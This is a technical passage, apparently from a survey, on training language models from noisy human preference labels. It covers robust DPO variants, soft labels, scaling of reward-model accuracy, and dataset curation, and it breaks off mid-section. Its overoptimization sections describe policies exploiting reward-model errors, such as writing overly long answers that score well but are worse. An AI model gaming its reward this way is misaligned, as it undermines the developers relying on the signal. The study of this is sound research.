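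The simulation leaves out human biases, and its policy was tiny by current standards. Experiments by Wang and colleagues partly replicate it with newer models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and GPT-5 as the judge. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by 5 to 9 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by another 8 to 11. As in the simulation, the losses grew as noise increased, though less sharply. The flips were added to any errors already in the human labels. If 17% of the labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40% would raise the error rate to about 43% rather than 57%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

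Gao and colleagues tried two common ways to prevent overfitting, and neither helped. Raising β gave no general improvement and sometimes reduced the win rate. Increasing dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, clearly reduced the win rate.

Filtering worked better for some kinds of noise than others. The researchers kept only pairs for which the gold reward implied a confident preference. At a threshold of 80%, they discarded over half the data, yet performance improved consistently under stochastic and Gaussian noise, where mistakes are concentrated in pairs with similar gold rewards. Filtering did not help against random flips, which are equally common in all pairs. At a 99% threshold, too little data remained and performance fell in every case. The confidence scores came from the gold reward, which developers don't have in practice. They would have to filter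 with an imperfect reward model, whose mistakes might overlap with those in the labels.

### Smoothing labels and correcting the loss

Other remedies change the loss so that training allows for errors. Call the ordinary DPO loss L(A) when the label says that A won, and L(B) when it says that B won. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing. For a comparison labelled A, it uses

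(1 − ε)L(A) + εL(B)

Smoothing treats a label for A as an 80% vote for A if ε is 0.2. The loss on a single pair is then lowest at a gap of 1.39, so training does not keep widening the gap. But smoothing does not undo the flips, and on average it has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. The flips turned a true preference of 80% into 68% in the data, and smoothing at the same rate lowers the best-fitting value to 61%.

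Recovering the true preference requires the opposite step. Solving the flip formula for p gives p = (observed share − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 68% back into 80%. For a pair with a single label the observed share is either 1 or 0, and the corrected values are 1.33 and −0.33. These make no sense as probabilities, but they can serve as weights. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use them in robust DPO (rDPO), whose loss for a comparison labelled A is

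[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is the correct label and the model scores it 1.39 above B, so L(A) is 0.22 and L(B) is 1.61. With ε at 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.24 when the label is correct and 2.07 when it is flipped. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, which is the loss a clean label would have given. The paper calls the loss unbiased because this equality holds for any model and any ε below one half.

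The correction works only on average. For a single comparison, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the gap in favour of the label grows. The loss also adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every comparison, including flipped ones. This constant is 0.33 at an error rate of 20% and 2 at 40%, whereas the whole weight in ordinary DPO never exceeds 1. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that flipped labels push harder in the wrong direction, and rely on the larger number of correct labels to outweigh them. This may fail if a network can memorize individual labels.

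rDPO's developers tested it by flipping 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs of film reviews and scoring the trained model's reviews with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. With flipped labels, DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO, which smooths the labels, averaged 0.83. Smoothing did help when they trained a reward model first and then used PPO, raising the average from 0.78 to 0.87, but the unbiased loss raised it further, to 0.94.

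The researchers knew ε for the film reviews because they had set it. For Anthropic's dialogue data, they tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. rDPO with that value also beat DPO and cDPO in win rate. This does not show that 10% of the human labels are wrong, because the best value also depends on how readily the model overfits.

### Reducing the weight of suspicious labels

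Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the error rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, multiplies the weight of each comparison by a factor proportional to

(probability the model gives to the label)^(1/β′)

β′ is a separate setting from the KL penalty weight, and a smaller β′ discounts suspicious labels more heavily. At the default of 1, the factor for a label to which the model gives 90% is nine times the factor for one to which it gives 10%. DPO alone gives the second label nine times the weight of the first, so the two labels end up with equal weight. The greatest weight goes to pairs for which the model's probability is near 50%.

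ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss equal to the probability the model gives that the response the rater rejected is the better one. This term can't exceed 1, however low a probability the model gives the rater's label. In the main experiments, it counts 14 times as much as the DPO loss. With that setting, a pair has a weight of about 1.0 when the model gives the rater's label a probability of 50%. The weight falls to 0.54 at 10% and 0.28 at 1%, whereas in ordinary DPO it would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.99.

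After each round of training, ROPO discards the 20% of comparisons with the largest losses. To keep those prompts, it generates new responses to them, treats each as worse than the original responses, and adds back the new pair with the smallest loss. The filter depends on ROPO's changed loss. Of the 20% of summary comparisons with the largest losses under ROPO, 60% had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the largest losses under DPO.

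With 40% of the labels flipped, ROPO's win rate on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, was 87.7%, compared with 82.7% for DPO. Most of the gain seems to have come from changing the loss, which alone raised the win rate to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly. Liang and colleagues, however, call filtering the most effective part of the method.

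Used on its own, ROPO's added term would not teach the model how large the minority is, even with perfect data. The term is lowest when the model gives 100% to whichever response the majority prefers, whether that majority is 99% or 51%. Flipped labels don't change this as long as the majority stays the same. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to preserve softer preferences, which they say could help to avoid discrimination against minorities.

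### Soft labels from several raters

If several people judge each pair, a developer can record how the votes split instead of only which response won. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls the winner's share of the votes, p̂, a soft label. One way to use it is to replace 1 − ε in the cDPO loss with p̂, so that training aims for a 70% preference for the winner when 70% of raters chose it.

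Matching the votes does not always produce the best responses. The paper shows this with an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, where higher-numbered actions earn more reward and the training data cluster around actions 20 and 70. cDPO predicted the preferences accurately, but its policy still chose most often from the cluster around action 20, where rewards are lower. DPO exaggerated the preferences and moved the policy towards high-reward actions. A developer who mostly wants the model's single most likely answer may prefer that exaggeration.

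The paper's alternative, geometric DPO, multiplies the score gap inside the DPO loss by 2p̂ − 1. A pair with 95% agreement keeps nine tenths of its gap, one with 55% keeps a tenth, and a tied pair has no effect on training. This is the familiar factor 1 − 2ε, with the share of minority votes in place of ε. The method can be used without knowing whether carelessness or differences in taste split the vote.

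The experiments took their soft labels from an AI judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, which can produce a probability directly. Estimating one from people would take several votes per comparison, and three raters can give only two values of p̂, 67% and 100%. The method also can't recover the true split once labelling errors have narrowed it, because a 68% vote could reflect either a real 68:32 split or an 80:20 split with errors.

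### A correction from 2026

Wang and colleagues published their method at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. They leave the labels alone and change what the model predicts. If the model gives A a probability of 80% and the error rate is 20%, the recorded label should favour A 68% of the time. Training compares this 68% with the labels. Up to a constant, the loss for a comparison labelled A is

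−ln[(1 − 2ε) × P(A preferred to B) + ε]

where P is the model's own prediction. With enough data, the loss is lowest when P equals the true preference. The formula works both for a reward model and for DPO, and the DPO version is called UDPO.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss, apart from the constant, and rejected it as biased. *Provably Robust DPO* counts a loss as unbiased only if its average on noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones for every possible model, and this loss fails that test. For Wang and colleagues, a loss is unbiased as long as the best-fitting model is the right one. Both methods would find that model with unlimited data, but the newer loss has an advantage when data is limited because it caps how much each comparison can add. At ε = 0.2, a single comparison can add at most 1.39 more to the loss than a perfectly fitted one, so a label that the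 model strongly contradicts soon loses its influence.

Wang and colleagues also claim that overestimating the error rate does no harm. Their proof assumes that, for each pair of responses, everyone prefers the same one. Suppose instead that 80% of raters prefer response A, 20% prefer B, and none make mistakes. If ε is set to 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 100% chance that a rater prefers A, so the correction treats the minority's real preference as error. Where people disagree for good reasons, a developer should not set ε high just to be safe.

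### Where the comparisons conflict

The table gives win rates after researchers flipped 40% of the labels. The first three rows compare the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, and the other rows compare them with the reference policy's responses, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Model and data | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Newest method in the test |
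|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 49.0 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 61.7 | Dr. DPO |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, summaries | 49.6 | 49.4 | 52.6 | – | ROPO, 75.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, summaries | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | – | ROPO, 79.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 69.8 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 81.6 | UDPO, 85.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 56.1 | 57.0 | 77.3 | 82.9 | UDPO, 77.2 |

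At this noise level, rDPO beats DPO in every row, while cDPO does not reliably help. The size of rDPO's advantage is much less certain, ranging from 3 to 21 points on the summaries alone.

The results also conflict for data without added flips, which is the case that matters to most developers. Liang and colleagues found that rDPO did worse than DPO for both models on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues found that rDPO did better on every dataset, with a lead of 14 points on summaries with Llama-3.2-3B. Wang's team searched for the best settings of each method, which may explain part of the difference. Dr. DPO's results are also uneven, as it beat UDPO on the heavily flipped summaries but beat plain DPO by less than half a point on UltraFeedback.

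Some of the gains probably have little to do with label errors. Wang and colleagues also tested IPO, a variant of DPO that penalizes gaps that are too large but doesn't allow for flipped labels. Averaged over dialogue and summaries at all three flip rates, IPO scored 81.8% with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 71.4% for DPO and 85.9% for UDPO. Limiting overconfidence was therefore enough to get most of UDPO's improvement over DPO. Because it can raise scores without correcting for label errors, a gain on unaltered data is weak evidence that the data contain many errors, although Wu's and Liang's teams both interpreted it that way. ROPO's 16-point lead over DPO on unaltered summaries could also come from its extra comparisons.

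One result suggests that these tests are imprecise. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, while its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 66% to 59%. The errors are unlikely to have improved the responses, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better. The researchers who proposed each method also found it the best overall in their own tests.

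### When errors depend on the responses

The corrections with a fixed ε assume that an error is equally likely whatever the responses contain. In practice, people are more likely to make mistakes when the truth is hard to check. Most people can see that a summary is in the wrong language, but many will miss a false date or a subtle bug in a program.

Suppose one pair in ten is hard, with a confident false answer that raters prefer to the correct one 60% of the time, and that raters choose wrongly on 5% of the easy pairs. The overall error rate is low, at 10.5%, but the correct answer gets only 40% of the votes on the hard pairs. Applying the rDPO correction with ε = 0.105 lowers that share to 37%, which strengthens the raters' mistake.

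Methods that discount suspicious labels can fail in the same way. If most raters choose the confident answer, the model learns to predict that choice. The labels from the few who checked the facts then have the largest losses, and ROPO's filter would discard them first. Wang and colleagues extend their proof to error rates that vary between pairs, but the proof still requires every rate to be below one half and every true preference to be certain.

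Errors can also favour one kind of response without reversing the majority on any pair. For example, each pair might contain a confident answer and a cautious one, with the confident answer correct in half the pairs and the cautious answer correct in the other half. Suppose raters choose the confident answer 95% of the time when it is correct, but choose the cautious answer only 70% of the time when that one is correct. The majority is right on every pair, but the confident answer wins (95 + 30)/2 = 62.5% of the comparisons, so a reward model that can't check the facts will score confident answers 0.51 higher.

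## How performance grows with the number of comparisons

Label errors are one reason to collect more comparisons. How much the extra comparisons help depends on whether success is measured by how often the reward model predicts a rater's choice or by how good the responses are after the policy has been trained to score highly.

### Accuracy of the reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy at predicting held-out human labels by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added a little over 3 points. If the trend continued, adding another 3 points would require 512,000 comparisons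 in total.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a similar rule for comparisons of helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, close to the figure for summaries, but doubling the model size adds only 0.5. The rule did not hold when the Anthropic researchers trained on the summary comparisons, where performance changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

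Accuracy also has a ceiling below 100%, because raters disagree. The summary labellers agreed 72% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeller's choice at most 83% of the time. Stiennon's team found that a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human.

One percentage point of reward model accuracy can still matter a great deal, because optimization favours the responses that the reward model overrates. A mistake that affects few test pairs can therefore affect most of a trained policy's responses.

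### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and under the strongest optimization its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

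Measuring the whole curve with human labellers would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold reward. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold reward was always labelled as better, so no label contradicted the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold reward.

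The gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted its gain over the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain = a√KL − b × KL

reinforcement learning: gain = √KL × (a − b ln √KL)

The researchers fitted the positive numbers a and b separately for each method and reward model. In both formulas, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain in gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returns to zero at a divergence of 25. Halving b would double the peak and move it to a divergence of 25. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold reward fell.

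The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it also predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000.

#### Why the gold reward falls

Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error. Selecting outputs with high learned rewards then partly selects for positive errors. If the gold rewards and the errors are both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of each gain in the learned reward is a gain in the gold reward. But the gold reward would still rise as long as the learned reward did, so this kind of error can't explain a fall in the gold reward.

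Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may learn that a longer answer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any the raters saw, even though the extra length no longer helps. The researchers say they had seen policies trained in this setting write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

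One prompt in their appendix was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 samples. Among 100, its top answer was a remark about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, although the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was a description of a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48. Results for single prompts do not follow the smooth average curve, and the gold reward also comes from a model, whose scores can be odd.

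Policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold reward at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This finding may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the gold reward. The formula fitted the win rates well, although a simple quadratic in √KL fitted them about as well.

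#### What more data changed

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models hardly beat chance, whatever their size, and optimizing against them raised the gold reward only a little. Above that threshold, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

To test whether the threshold was caused by too few training steps, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained some models for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Compared with one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the extra passes did not change the gold reward at all, while the additional comparisons raised it substantially.

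The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not hold elsewhere. The researchers were surprised that larger models did not have a much lower threshold, and noted that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. More data raised the peak gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the values of a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. The study therefore gave no formula for the effect of each extra comparison.

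"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also suggests that when developers collect comparisons matters. If they split training into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, the paper's formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold reward of b√KL × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the steps in √KL add up. The extra reward comes from the b term because each new reward model is trained on responses from the current policy.

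### Why the comparisons must cover the policy's responses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a mathematical account of the same problem. They assume that a response's true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer estimates the weights from M comparisons and trains a cautious policy, described below. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by no more than

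C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / M) × coverage term

where C is a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Apart from constants, no method can guarantee a faster rate in d and M. Flipped labels would slow learning further, by the factor derived earlier.

The coverage term is larger when the compared pairs reveal less about the value of the features that the best policy's responses have. Suppose one feature is whether an answer cites a source, and the two responses differ in this feature in only 1% of pairs. Only those pairs show what raters think of citations, so 100,000 comparisons are as informative about this feature as 1,000 pairs that all differ in it. The coverage term is then ten times as large as it would be if every pair differed. If no pair differs, the term is infinite, and more comparisons of the same kind will not help.

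Poor coverage is dangerous for a policy that simply chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. A bad answer might appear in only one comparison and have a 30% chance of winning it. If it wins, it may get the highest estimated reward, however many comparisons the developer collects for the other answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a case with only four possible responses, this policy's expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more for any number of comparisons.

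The cautious policy avoids this by using the low end of the plausible range for each reward instead of the best estimate. A response with one lucky win has a wide range, so it gets a low value. In the four-response case, this policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The calculation is impractical for a large neural network, but Zhu and colleagues argue that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy among responses that the data cover. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that the penalty did no better than early stopping is some evidence against this, though early stopping also keeps the policy close to where it started.

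### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

A developer must choose how far to let the policy move from its reference, and a better reward model should make it safe to go further. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates this choice to the number of comparisons.

Their theory starts from a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy picks among suitable responses without any knowledge of their rewards. Raters compare M pairs, which someone has chosen without knowing the rewards or the later prompts. The trained policy may use the labels in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its expected gain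 in gold reward then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of K and M limits the policy. More comparisons therefore do not raise the limit when K is small, and a larger divergence does not raise it when M is small.

#### A sketch of the proof

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality of information theory. For any positive number t,

t × gain ≤ K + ln E₀[exp(t × (reward − average reward))]

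where E₀ is an average over the reference policy's responses. For normally distributed rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about unlabelled responses, so the policy can expect only an average reward from one of those. Even with the exact reward of every labelled response, the policy could do no better than choose the best suitable one, or an unlabelled response if all the labelled ones are poor. The largest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln m) on average, and setting m = 2pM gives the second limit. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the choice of an unlabelled response.

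Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and have raters compare every pair, as in a round-robin tournament, which uses at most M comparisons. With perfect labels, this gives a complete ranking. With Bradley-Terry raters, they rank the responses by their share of wins, and the loss from ranking mistakes shrinks to zero as the tournament grows. The policy then draws about e^K suitable responses at random from the tournament and chooses the highest ranked. For fixed p and large K and M, its gain is at least the limit divided by √2. Noisy labels change how many comparisons it takes to approach this gain, but not how the gain grows with M.

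#### What the formula implies

The logarithm and the square root together make the growth very slow. With the scale constants set to one and K large enough not to matter, the limit is √(ln M). It is 3.03 for 10,000 comparisons and 3.39 for 100,000, so ten times as much data raises it by about 12%. Doubling the limit from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶ comparisons.

In practice, the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M. Under the upper limit, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by ln 10, or 2.3. For best-of-N, where the divergence is roughly ln N − 1, that means ten times as many samples per prompt. The tournament method can use only half of that increase, or about three times as many samples. In reinforcement learning, a developer would lower β until the measured divergence reached the new budget. The rule can't give the starting budget, because nobody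 knows p for real prompts. It is more useful for adjusting a budget that has already worked with a smaller dataset.

The theorem does not imply that exceeding the budget does harm, because its proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels. With such a model, a larger K never lowers the expected gold reward. The warning about overoptimization comes from experiments with real reward models, whose scores are wrong in ways that a policy can exploit.

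The formula also differs from Zhu and colleagues' result, in which the policy approaches the best possible reward much faster, at a rate of 1/√M, because the two make different assumptions about how responses are related. Zhu and colleagues assume that rewards depend on a few shared features, so every comparison helps to score every response, and there is soon little left to learn. The formula assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, and more data helps only by enlarging the pool of responses to choose from. Real reward models generalize, but not perfectly, so they fall somewhere between the two.

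### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They took 1,000 English prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter language model. They grouped the responses into 300 pairs per prompt, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

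For the test, the same language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers selected responses by best-of-N for many values of N and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also reweighted each prompt's responses by exp(score/β), which approximates the ideal policy that reinforcement learning aims for.

They fitted four curves to the peak gold rewards of ten reward models in each setting. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for five of the settings.

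| Reward model | Labels | Selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

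The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, and over that range √(log M) is nearly a linear function of log M. √(log M) fit the results better for the larger reward models, but there was no significant difference for the smallest. The choice between the two curves makes a moderate difference for planning. Extrapolated to 300 million comparisons, √(log M) predicts a further gain of about 0.85 times the whole gain measured in the experiment, while log M predicts about 1.1 times.

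For the noisy runs, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. Growth was still roughly logarithmic, but the fits were looser, with R² of about 0.95 to 0.96. The 97 to 99% range in the paper's abstract describes only the runs with exact labels. Slow growth also makes noise look less harmful at large M. If errors made 300,000 comparisons only as useful as 30,000, √(ln M) would fall by 10%.

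#### How far the results carry over

The theory matches the experiment less directly than the fits suggest. The test prompts and their responses did not appear in the training data. Under a literal reading of the theory, labels provide no information about responses outside the compared pairs, so the reward models should have gained nothing. The theory applies only if a "response" means a kind of answer that recurs across prompts, with p describing how often it does. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers examined, where the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The theory is therefore best treated as one possible explanation for the measured logarithmic growth.

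The experiment also varied the number of prompts and training steps along with the number of comparisons. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A developer who collected 600 comparisons on 600 different prompts would probably get a better reward model. Each training step used 600 comparisons, and each model made one pass through its data, so training took one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The experiment did not separate the effect of new data from that of extra steps, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done by repeating the same comparisons.

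Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters or train a policy, and they leave both to future work. Best-of-N and reweighting can only choose among responses that the reference policy has written, and at N = 8,192 the KL divergence from that policy is about 8. Full reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the reference and produce text unlike anything in the comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed overoptimization mainly to such text.

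### Very large preference datasets

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more than 300,000 comparisons by drawing on votes people had already cast. The team, mostly from Alibaba, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured their loss on other preference datasets during training.

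On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent replies that contained a factual error or were off topic, the loss fell as a power law for every model size, meaning that each doubling of the data reduced it by the same proportion. On questions with checkable answers, including mathematics and code, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The smallest model did not improve on any of these tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones. On tests of people's or GPT-4's general preferences, no model kept improving with more data.

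The WorldPM team suspects that the general-preference tests reward style. Early in training, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs was 82% when people had preferred the longer answer and only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same and the second slowly rose. The model thus learned almost at once to favour longer answers, and much of what it learned from millions of additional pairs was how to recognize exceptions. A model that relies less on length will do worse on a test whose labels favour long answers. Adjusting the scores for style put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the general-preference tests, but scores still did not improve with more data, so style can explain only part of the result.

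These power laws are compatible with the much slower growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. *WorldPM* measured how well a reward model predicts choices between given pairs, while Aouad and colleagues measured the gold reward of the best response a reward model could find. As the counting argument shows, even with a perfect ranking, the best response improves only slowly as the pool of responses grows.

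WorldPM includes one test closer to that second measure, in which reward models chose the best of 256 responses and AI judges scored the choices. With the largest model, results on the benchmark Alpaca Eval were best after 600,000 pairs, while results on another, Arena Hard, kept improving until about 10 million. The judge's instructions call for concise answers on Arena Hard but not on Alpaca Eval, so the best amount of data depended partly on the judging criteria.

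Training first on the forum votes also helped when models were later trained on ordinary preference data, especially when there was little of it. On a test of judging code, starting from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% when the later training used about 7,000 human comparisons. The gain was 2.9 points with about 100,000 comparisons and 1.3 points with about 800,000.

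The size of a dataset is a poor guide to performance unless its source is also known. Before choosing StackExchange, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.4% with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, although most of the test was unrelated to mathematics.

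## Which comparisons are worth collecting

As the forum results showed, the source of the comparisons can matter more than their number. Even a correct label may teach a reward model very little. If 10,000 prompts all ask for cover letters, the last few thousand add almost nothing. If one response is clear and the other is gibberish, the reward model probably ranks them correctly already. And if the policy would never write anything like either response, the reward model learns little from the comparison about the text it will score during policy training.

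### Small, carefully labelled datasets

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) chose a varied set of prompts before anyone rated a response. They sorted prompts shared by ChatGPT users into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly from them, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. Two different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models, answered each prompt. At least three people then scored every response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

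HelpSteer2 has only 10,681 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same starting model scored 73.9% after training on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, which are roughly ten times as numerous, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, where one person rated each response. Careful labelling doesn't explain all of the improvement, because HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger models than the original, and its reward model learned to predict five scores per response, which carry more information than a binary preference.

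Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its instructions, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest scores for each response. Dropping the 10% of samples with the largest remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791. Part of that rise comes from removing the scores and samples on which raters disagreed most, which probably explains much of the difference from the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found for HelpSteer2.

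*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 40,476 pairs, with responses from 17 models. Annotators needed degrees in relevant subjects for the science prompts, software engineering experience for the code prompts and fluency in the relevant language for prompts in 13 languages. The best reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones in varying styles, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The same starting model scored 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on HelpSteer2's preference data.

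These two best scores came from different reward models, one trained only on the 8,063 multilingual pairs (RM-Bench) and the other on the remaining 32,000 or so (JudgeBench). A model trained on all the data scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, worse than either of them on both tests. The multilingual model relied much less on response length, and training on both kinds of data seems to have weakened that advantage without adding a new one. Adding comparisons can therefore lower a score, even if they are well labelled, when they reward different things from the rest of the data.

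### Curating millions of existing pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead started with a large collection of 40 million pairs from public datasets. They used a small human team to guide AI models in deciding which labels to trust, and kept 26 million pairs.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer would need. Human raters corrected these notes for a sample of pairs and chose the better response. They had to search the web to check facts and could ask an AI model to run code, but they made the final decision. The researchers used these "gold" labels to test a reward model trained on "silver" labels from an AI.

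The researchers used the reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. For each gold pair that the model ranked wrongly, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a pair that it ranked correctly with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, so they retrieved only one when p was 90%. Several AI models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar gold examples, and the researchers combined the models' votes.

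The second stage handled the remaining millions of pairs without people. If the reward model gave an existing label a probability above 50%, the pair stayed. Otherwise, the AI judges decided. Another filter kept labels that agreed with both a second reward model, trained only on the gold data, and either the first reward model or the judges.

The table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage for an early version with 16 million pairs.

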